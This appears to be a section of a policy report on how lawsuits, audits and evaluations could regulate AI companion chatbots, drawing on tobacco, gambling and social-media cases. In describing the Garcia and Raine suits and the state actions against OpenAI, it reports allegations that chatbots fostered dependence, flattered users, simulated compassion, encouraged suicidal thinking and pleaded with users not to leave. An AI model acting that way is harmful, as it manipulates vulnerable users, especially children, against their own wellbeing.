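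Juul's settlements came faster than the cigarette companies' and were much smaller. From 2021 to 2023 the company agreed to pay states more than $1 billion over claims that it had marketed e-cigarettes to teenagers and misled buyers about nicotine. In December 2022 it also settled more than 5,000 suits by individuals, school districts and others. The share of American high-school students who vaped had already fallen from 27.5% in 2019 to 14.1% in 2022, after a higher minimum age, limits on flavoured cartridges and the pandemic. In 2022 teenage vapers most often named Puff Bar, a disposable e-cigarette, as their usual brand. The suits against Juul came too late to explain most of the decline in vaping, and they did not stop teenagers from switching brands.

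### Why gamblers' suits mostly failed

Scott Stevens stole about $7 million from his employer, gambled heavily on slot machines at a West Virginia casino, and killed himself in 2012. His widow sued the casino and the manufacturer IGT. In 2016 the state's highest court ruled that neither had a duty to protect gamblers from compulsive gambling. The court noted that the legislature had already authorised the machines and regulated them in detail.

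In Australia, the former gambler Shonica Guy sued Crown casino and the manufacturer Aristocrat over Dolphin Treasure, the game with only one King on its first reel. She asked the court to declare the design misleading and unfair, but did not seek compensation. The Federal Court dismissed her case in 2018. It found she had not proved that the game would mislead an ordinary player, and it gave weight to regulators' approval of the machine.

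Courts were also reluctant to blame a company for an adult's decision to keep betting. But drafters can address the part of the defence that relies on official approval. If a law sets minimum standards for companions, a company that meets them will argue that it has done enough. Adam's Law addresses this by stating that its duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them.

### The 2026 trials over social media

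Similar arguments about compulsive design have done better against social media companies, partly because the plaintiffs began using the platforms as children. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted as a child and that the addiction had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, rather than the videos' content. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

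New Mexico has won much larger amounts from Meta. In August a judge ruled that the company had helped fuel a crisis in young people's mental health and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention. The order rests on public nuisance (Lopez, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, 2026), a claim that someone has damaged a right the whole community shares. With an earlier judgment, the total came to $942 million. The Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes that investors seemed unconcerned, since Meta had made about $60 billion in profit in 2025.

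In a separate New Mexico case, penalties for deception reached billions of dollars because they were counted per violation. The jury found 43,899,720 violations in Meta's misleading statements to Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge reduced it to $25 billion in October, or about $570 per violation. The judgment concerned Meta's statements, so it is not a precedent on addictive design.

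The other large case ended in a settlement. A federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August over claims that Meta had built features that drove compulsive use by children and had misled families about the risks. Eight days later Meta settled with nearly every state. Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives $17.1 billion and reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. The main changes for users under 18 are:

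- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- a block on most use between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no notifications during school hours, apart from direct messages and security alerts
- hidden "like" counts.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

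About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying matching sums. If they do, Meta's own daily limit drops to one hour. The clause is meant to address Meta's argument that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, although neither competitor had to agree to it.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, told reporters that the settlement "allows Meta to define harm". He argued that time limits leave the recommendation system largely unchanged and that teenagers may still crave more when they reach the limit. He was more positive about the age checks because the settlement sets measurable goals for them, according to ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026). *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*, by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, reports that Florida stayed out because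 its attorney general thought the terms too weak. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

### Lawsuits over AI companions

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a sexualised and dependent relationship with a chatbot. Character.AI argued the First Amendment protected the conversations, and pointed to the safety features it had added. Google said it had not built or managed the app.

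In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. In the TechRadar interview *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*, the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero describes this as a ruling that AI companions are products. That description is too broad, because the ruling was one trial judge's preliminary decision about some of the claims. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, and the public saw little of the evidence.

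Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. California named Adam's Law after him. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that he broke its terms of use, that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but the rest of the conversation may still have been unsafe. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

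On 14 October 2026, eight states separately sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The suits also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, violence and suicide. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September.

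OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants rules that apply to the whole industry. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average is weak evidence against a claim of dependence because it can hide a small number of heavy users. If one teenager in fifty used ChatGPT for four hours a day and the other forty-nine for ten minutes each, the average would still be 14.6 minutes.

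In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with their AI companions, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. The orders do not accuse the companies of anything, but the companies must answer them. The answers could give the agency much the same evidence that the states spent years getting from cigarette makers.

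### What California and New York add

From July 2027, Adam's Law lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue a companion company for damages and legal fees. Emotional harm counts only if it is serious distress, and financial loss only if it exceeds $1,000. The right to sue covers failures in crisis response, default settings, AI notices and the measures against manipulative conduct, but not the sale of a child's data. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

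Only New York's attorney general can sue under the state's new law. The text from the New York State Senate lets a court order a company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it, in addition to the penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Losing a model could cost a company far more than the fines. The law also cancels any clause in the terms of use that waives or limits a company's liability.

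Vague wording makes such penalties harder to enforce. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several of the law's categories are undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A company the state sues will raise this in court.

### Free speech and Section 230

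Companies argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, and that users have a right to receive them even if no human wrote them. The judge in Garcia's case allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' rights. Companies can also cite many failed suits against artists and publishers. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. If courts could award damages whenever words contributed to a death, few people would dare publish anything about despair.

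Plaintiffs reply that a song is the same for every listener, whereas a companion answers one person and adapts to what that person has confided. They also say their claims concern how the company built the product, not the ideas it expresses. This second argument is strong for notifications and time limits but weaker when the alleged defect is a sentence the chatbot wrote.

Suing over the training objective avoids some of the First Amendment difficulty, because rewarding a model for return visits is a business decision that does not depend on any particular message. A company could answer that novelists also end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and that the law cannot punish them for it. This comparison is somewhat persuasive for adults who enjoy long stories, but much less so for a child whom the companion discourages from sleeping. Deception claims are the strongest, since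 the First Amendment does not protect a company that misleads customers about its product.

Another problem is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Meta and YouTube say it protects them from liability for the harm K.G.M. described, because other people made the videos. Her lawyers answered that the companies had built autoplay themselves. A federal appeals court accepted a similar distinction in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

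The immunity fits companions poorly, because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI did not rely on it when asking the court to dismiss Garcia's case. A company could still argue that the model only rearranges text by other people, or that a user wrote the character's description and steered the conversation. Those arguments might help where a user designed an abusive character, but they seem unlikely to protect a company whose own training encouraged the model to plead with users to stay.

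### How large damages have to be

Suppose a feature that keeps users talking earns a company $30 million, and there is a 20% chance that a court will make the company pay for the harm it causes. The feature stops being profitable when

0.20 × damages > $30 million,

which means damages above $150 million. That equals 25 verdicts the size of K.G.M.'s. A better chance of detection reduces the amount needed:

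| Chance of having to pay | Damages needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $600 million |
| 20% | $150 million |
| 50% | $60 million |

Delay raises the $150 million figure to about $238 million if the company pays six years later and values money at 8% a year. Making the company return its profits is not enough by itself. With a 20% chance of having to return $30 million, the company loses only $6 million on average and keeps $24 million. California's penalty for negligence would reach $150 million if one violation affected 30,000 children. Meta's settlement is far larger, but the unconditional part comes to about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly 2% of its 2025 profit.

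Very large damages can also make products worse. A company that fears a lawsuit over every conversation about suicide might train its chatbot to end them immediately, which would remove help that some users say kept them alive. Courts should therefore consider whether the company tested its crisis responses and acted on the results, because no company can prevent every bad reply.

Damages beyond what a company owns do not add to deterrence. If a company has only about $32 million to lose, roughly the winning bid for Character.AI's platform, a 20% chance of liability costs it at most $6.4 million on average, however high the damages, so it would still profit from the $30 million feature. New York partly addresses this by letting courts hold affiliated companies liable if they structured themselves to avoid paying. A law could also require companion companies to carry insurance. Insurers would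 then have their own reason to ask how a companion treats users who try to leave, and could charge the company more if the companion pleads with them to stay.

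## Testing, auditing and evaluating the rules

Courts examine a product after someone has been hurt. Regulators can check products before sale and later measure whether a rule is reducing harm. Gambling and tobacco regulators have checked products extensively but have done much less to measure the effects of their rules.

### Checking a product before sale

Slot machine makers send each new game to a testing laboratory, usually a private firm that the maker pays. The laboratory checks the random number generator and the payout rate against a technical standard. It also records a digital signature of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors can use the signature to confirm that a machine in a casino runs the approved version.

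This works well against cheating, but a laboratory will pass anything the standard leaves out, as happened with losses disguised as wins. A laboratory could certify that a companion shows its AI notice and refers suicidal users to a helpline without testing how it responds when a user says goodbye. The signature is still worth copying, because if companies registered an identifier for every version of a companion, a regulator could establish which version a user was talking to at a given time.

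The United States has a more demanding test for new tobacco products. Under a 2009 law, the maker must show that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch to it against the people who might take up nicotine because of it. A test like this would suit AI companions better than a checklist because it covers benefits as well as harms.

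The tobacco review has worked badly. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 were exempt, so the FDA never reviewed the most dangerous products. Companies applied for authorisation of more than six million products, mostly e-cigarette liquids, by a September 2020 deadline. By mid-2024 the FDA had authorised 34 e-cigarette products, while shops openly sold thousands of unauthorised ones. Juul applied in 2020, and the FDA refused its application in 2022 before authorising its products in 2025.

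China and California both start with the company's own assessment:

| | Who checks | What they judge | When they look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine certification | A laboratory the maker pays | Whether the game meets a technical standard | When the software changes |
| US tobacco review | The FDA | Whether selling the product protects public health | When the product changes, or if new evidence of harm appears |
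| China's filing for companions | The company, then provincial officials | Safety measures, training data, crisis response, patterns of use | Every year, after major changes, and when the user base passes a threshold |
| California's Adam's Law | The company, then an outside auditor from 2029 | Whether the company has policies that meet the law and follows them | Every two years, and before a change that raises the risk |

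In China, a company must file an assessment before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). App stores must check that the company has filed before they list its app. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's health has suffered, but officials can also order a company to stop the service.

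China's measures forbid a companion to obstruct a user who wants to leave, but the annual review covers paperwork and does not require anyone to test whether companions comply. An official could do so in an afternoon by saying goodbye to a companion a few hundred times.

### California's audits

The first audits under Adam's Law are due by 1 January 2029. The auditor may see any document reasonably needed, but the company can require the auditor to read documents at its offices and can restrict note-taking. The state's attorney general receives a summary, and can obtain the full report only "for cause" and with trade secrets blacked out. The public gets a high-level summary.

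Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit. That almost certainly exempts Character.AI, whose platform sold for about $32 million, and probably all five apps that De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative. The audits will mostly cover general assistants from large companies. Smaller companies still have to assess their own risks, but no outsider has to check the assessments.

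The bill was stronger earlier in the year. Drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) included a yearly public report on the audits, punitive damages, and a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a version in which the attorney general would also have written independence rules for auditors and set up a process for qualified researchers. None of this is in the final law. An industry coalition's April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The drafts don't show who asked for which change.

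A related statute, AB 1405, now governs the auditors' independence. Early drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job the day after signing the report.

The independence rules apply to registered auditors, but the register need not exist until 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. A company may therefore be able to get its first audit done early by someone not yet bound by those rules. Running the register will also cost money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier draft at $5 million to $10 million a year.

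### Bernstein's case for approval and recall

Bernstein would go much further than California. She wants companies to show before launch that a companion has working guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Since many companions are already on the market, she considers the power to recall them more urgent. It would let an agency withdraw an unsafe companion until the company had fixed it.

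Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that companies act because they know regulators could force them to. Software is easier to recall than a car, since a company can change or disable a feature remotely. OpenAI in effect carried out a voluntary recall when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Under Bernstein's proposal, companies would also have to report harms and changes in use, such as users spending more hours, and schools might have to report on AI tutors that act as companions.

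She answers the objection about cost by pointing out that companies already collect these data for their own purposes. This answer is good for reporting but weaker for approval, where the expense comes from trials and waiting. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) puts the time to market at about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. A companion updated weekly would go through about 360 versions in seven years.

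The FDA lets makers of medical software get a plan for future changes approved in advance. A regulator of AI companions could similarly approve a set of tests, let any update that passed them go out the same day, and hold a full review only when the company changed what it rewards the model for in training.

Deciding what the company would have to prove is harder. Nobody can show in a four-week trial that a companion leaves a child's social development intact. That would take years, and the children in the study would have to use the product that the regulator was keeping from them. Bernstein argues that proposed bans for minors are really recalls, because a company can redesign its companion and return to the market. But if no company can produce the evidence needed to return, the recall is in effect a ban. It would be more workable to base approval on things a company can test, such as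 how its companion replies when a user says goodbye.

Requiring approval before a companion is released could also face a free-speech challenge, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that require official permission before someone speaks. Bernstein replies that flattery and human-like design are functions of a product, and that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech. She relies on the Garcia ruling, which was only preliminary. Recalling a companion after a documented failure is easier to defend than requiring approval of every companion in advance, and a recall limited to notifications or reward settings is easier still.

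### Who pays for the evidence

Tobacco companies spent decades funding research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the gap.

British gambling companies used to fund research and treatment through voluntary donations, but since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy. A fifth of it goes to research, and the companies do not choose the projects. A similar levy on AI companion companies would pay for independent researchers, but those researchers would still need access to the companies' records of conversations. Without those records, outsiders cannot repeat studies like the one OpenAI did on emotional use of ChatGPT.

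Governments can also come to depend on revenue from the products they regulate. When Britain cut the maximum stake on betting terminals to £2, the Treasury raised the tax on online casino games from 15% to 21% to replace the lost revenue. This gave it a financial interest in the online games that some players moved to. In China, the state tobacco monopoly supplies roughly 7% of government revenue.

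No government earns much from AI companions yet. The pressure against regulating them comes instead from the hope of economic growth and, as Brookings notes, from the argument that regulation would help China win the AI competition. A levy on hours of conversation would give the state a direct reason to want people to keep talking, so a flat fee or a levy on the number of users would be safer. Penalties under Adam's Law go to the prosecutors who bring the cases, which rewards enforcement rather than use.

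### Illicit tobacco and offshore gambling

Australia has some of the world's highest cigarette taxes and now has a very large illegal market. The government's Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner estimated that illegal products made up 50% to 60% of tobacco sold in 2024–25. FTI Consulting, commissioned by tobacco companies, estimated the share at about 39% in 2024.

Companies that want lower taxes have a reason to exaggerate illicit trade, and Gallagher and colleagues (2019) found that industry-funded estimates of it generally exceeded independent ones. In this case the official figure is higher than the industry's, so a regulator cannot dismiss the problem as lobbying. Daily smoking still fell, from 11% of Australians aged 14 and over in 2019 to 8.3% in 2022–23, though much of the growth in illegal sales came later.

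Estimates of offshore and other illegal gambling are shakier:

- Frontier Economics, in work for Britain's Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, estimated in 2024 that people staked up to £4.3 billion a year with unlicensed operators.
- Yield Sec, in work for the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which wants tighter rules, estimated that illegal operators took £379 million from British online gamblers in the first half of 2025, or 9% of the market.

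The first number counts stakes, which makes it look much larger. If operators kept 5% of the stakes, players would have lost about £215 million in a year, well below the second estimate. Anyone quoting such figures should state who paid for them and whether they count stakes or losses.

Illegal supply makes a rule less effective, but not necessarily ineffective. In Norway, more than 70% of the slot machines' revenue did not move to other recorded gambling.

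### Small apps and models run at home

Unregulated companion apps are the closest equivalent to illegal cigarettes. The analysis for the California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly. Instead of training a model, a small developer can take an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, write a few companion characters and launch within days. If a regulator closes the app, the developer can relaunch it under another name.

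Bernstein would enforce the rules through Apple's and Google's app stores and through payment companies, which the United States has already used against offshore gambling sites. This approach should work against apps that need new customers and subscription income. It would not reach free companions that run in a web browser, and it would give Apple and Google considerable power over what people may use.

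A person can also run an open-weight model on a home computer, with no operator to audit, no usage record and no reminder. But no company sends notifications, and nobody is optimising the model to bring that person back unless its original developer trained it that way. The setup takes some skill and a fairly powerful machine. For now, this is more like growing tobacco at home than buying it illegally, and people drafting rules should worry more about the small apps.

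Australian smokers have a strong reason to buy illegally, since an illegal pack can cost less than half as much as a legal one. Most AI companions are already free, so users who leave a regulated app will do so mainly because the rule has removed something they liked. Many users would therefore have a reason to switch if regulators banned romance or memory, but hardly any would if regulators banned apps from pleading with departing users.

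### How to find out whether a companion rule works

Players responded to Britain's £50 rule on betting terminals by splitting their bets. The rule had looked well targeted, and only detailed weekly records showed what players were doing. Before a rule on AI companions takes effect, the regulator must arrange four things needed to evaluate it.

The regulator should publish one main outcome before the evaluation starts. It might be the share of heavy users who say they lost sleep or missed schoolwork because of a companion in the past three months. If the evaluator chooses among twenty outcomes afterwards, one will probably look good by chance. The regulator should also commit to measuring loneliness, in case the rule takes away something people relied on.

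A company could apply the new limits to a random half of accounts on 1 July and to the rest six months later. Delaying the limits for half the users is a drawback, but for an untested rule, the delay is easier to justify than never learning whether the rule works.

**Comparison group.** When a rule takes effect for some accounts before others, the accounts still waiting serve as the comparison group. Adam's Law covers every child from 1 July 2027, so evaluators will have to compare California's teenagers with those in states that have no such law. If reported harm fell from 10% to 8% in California and from 10% to 9% elsewhere, about one percentage point of California's fall could be attributed to the law. But if companies apply California's rules nationwide, harm may fall everywhere and the law will seem to have had no effect.

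A cap on one app may shift use to others, so participants could share their phones' screen-time reports to help evaluators check for this. If a cap cuts a teenager's time on one companion app from 150 minutes a day to 100, but time on other companions rises from 10 minutes to 45, the total has fallen by only 15 minutes. Evaluators should also survey participants about borrowed accounts and other devices.

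The sample has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 10% to 8% among heavy users, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200 people.

Finding them is harder than surveying them. If 2% of users are heavy users, an evaluator without company records must screen 3,200 / 0.02 = 160,000 people for each group. Averaging everyone together would be worse still:

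| Method | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Pick out heavy users from company records | 3,200 |
| Screen random users until there are 3,200 heavy ones | 160,000 |
| Survey random users and average them all | About 1.1 million |

The last row assumes that 1% of other users report harm and that the rule doesn't affect them. All three rows assume that everyone answers. If only 30% do, even the first method requires inviting about 10,700 heavy users per group.

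Introducing the rule county by county would increase the required sample again, because people in the same county tend to be alike. With 160 heavy users surveyed per county and a correlation of 0.01 between them, each group would need 52 counties, or about 8,300 people. California has only 58 counties. Randomising accounts is much more efficient, but only the companies can do it, so the law has to require them to.

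### The data a regulator must be able to demand

Besides training and launch records, an evaluator needs:

- the full distribution of time spent, by age band, with the heaviest 1% and 2% reported separately
- the share of revenue that comes from those users
- a dated log of every version, so that changes in use can be matched to updates
- the number of users classed as minors, and of parents who changed the default limits
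- the ability to send a survey to a random sample of accounts and link the answers to usage.

The last item raises a privacy problem. The company could send the invitations and attach a random code to each person's usage figures, while participants send their answers straight to independent researchers. The researchers would see minutes of use and answers but no names or conversations, and the company would not see the answers.

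Adam's Law does not require companies to report any of these figures routinely, but China's assessments cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. California will have a public channel for complaints by 2028, but complaints cannot show how common a harm is. The state also has to collect its baseline before July 2027. New York has only weeks left to collect its own, because its law takes effect on 1 January.

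### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws but has not yet done so for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the situation at the end of November. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to cancel state laws. No court had settled the matter, partly because Colorado replaced its law before a judge could rule.

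A bill would be a more serious threat. A House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower and concerns the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

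Those are the main tools a state would use to supervise companions. The bill makes exceptions for laws that protect minors and for rules on companies that deploy AI, so Adam's Law would probably survive. A similar law for adults would be less likely to survive, especially if it regulated training, because developers do the training. A drafter could reduce the risk by placing the duty on whoever offers the companion to the public. But many companies both develop and operate companions, and a court might read "developer" broadly.

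None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control the House, and Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a version of it that sets a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws in place.

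Federal bills on children's safety could also override state companion laws, even if another federal statute has an exception for minors. In June, the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported a competing measure in the Senate. For now, state companion laws remain enforceable. A state that wants usage data should require it in its own law and make that requirement severable, so that it survives if a court strikes down the rest.
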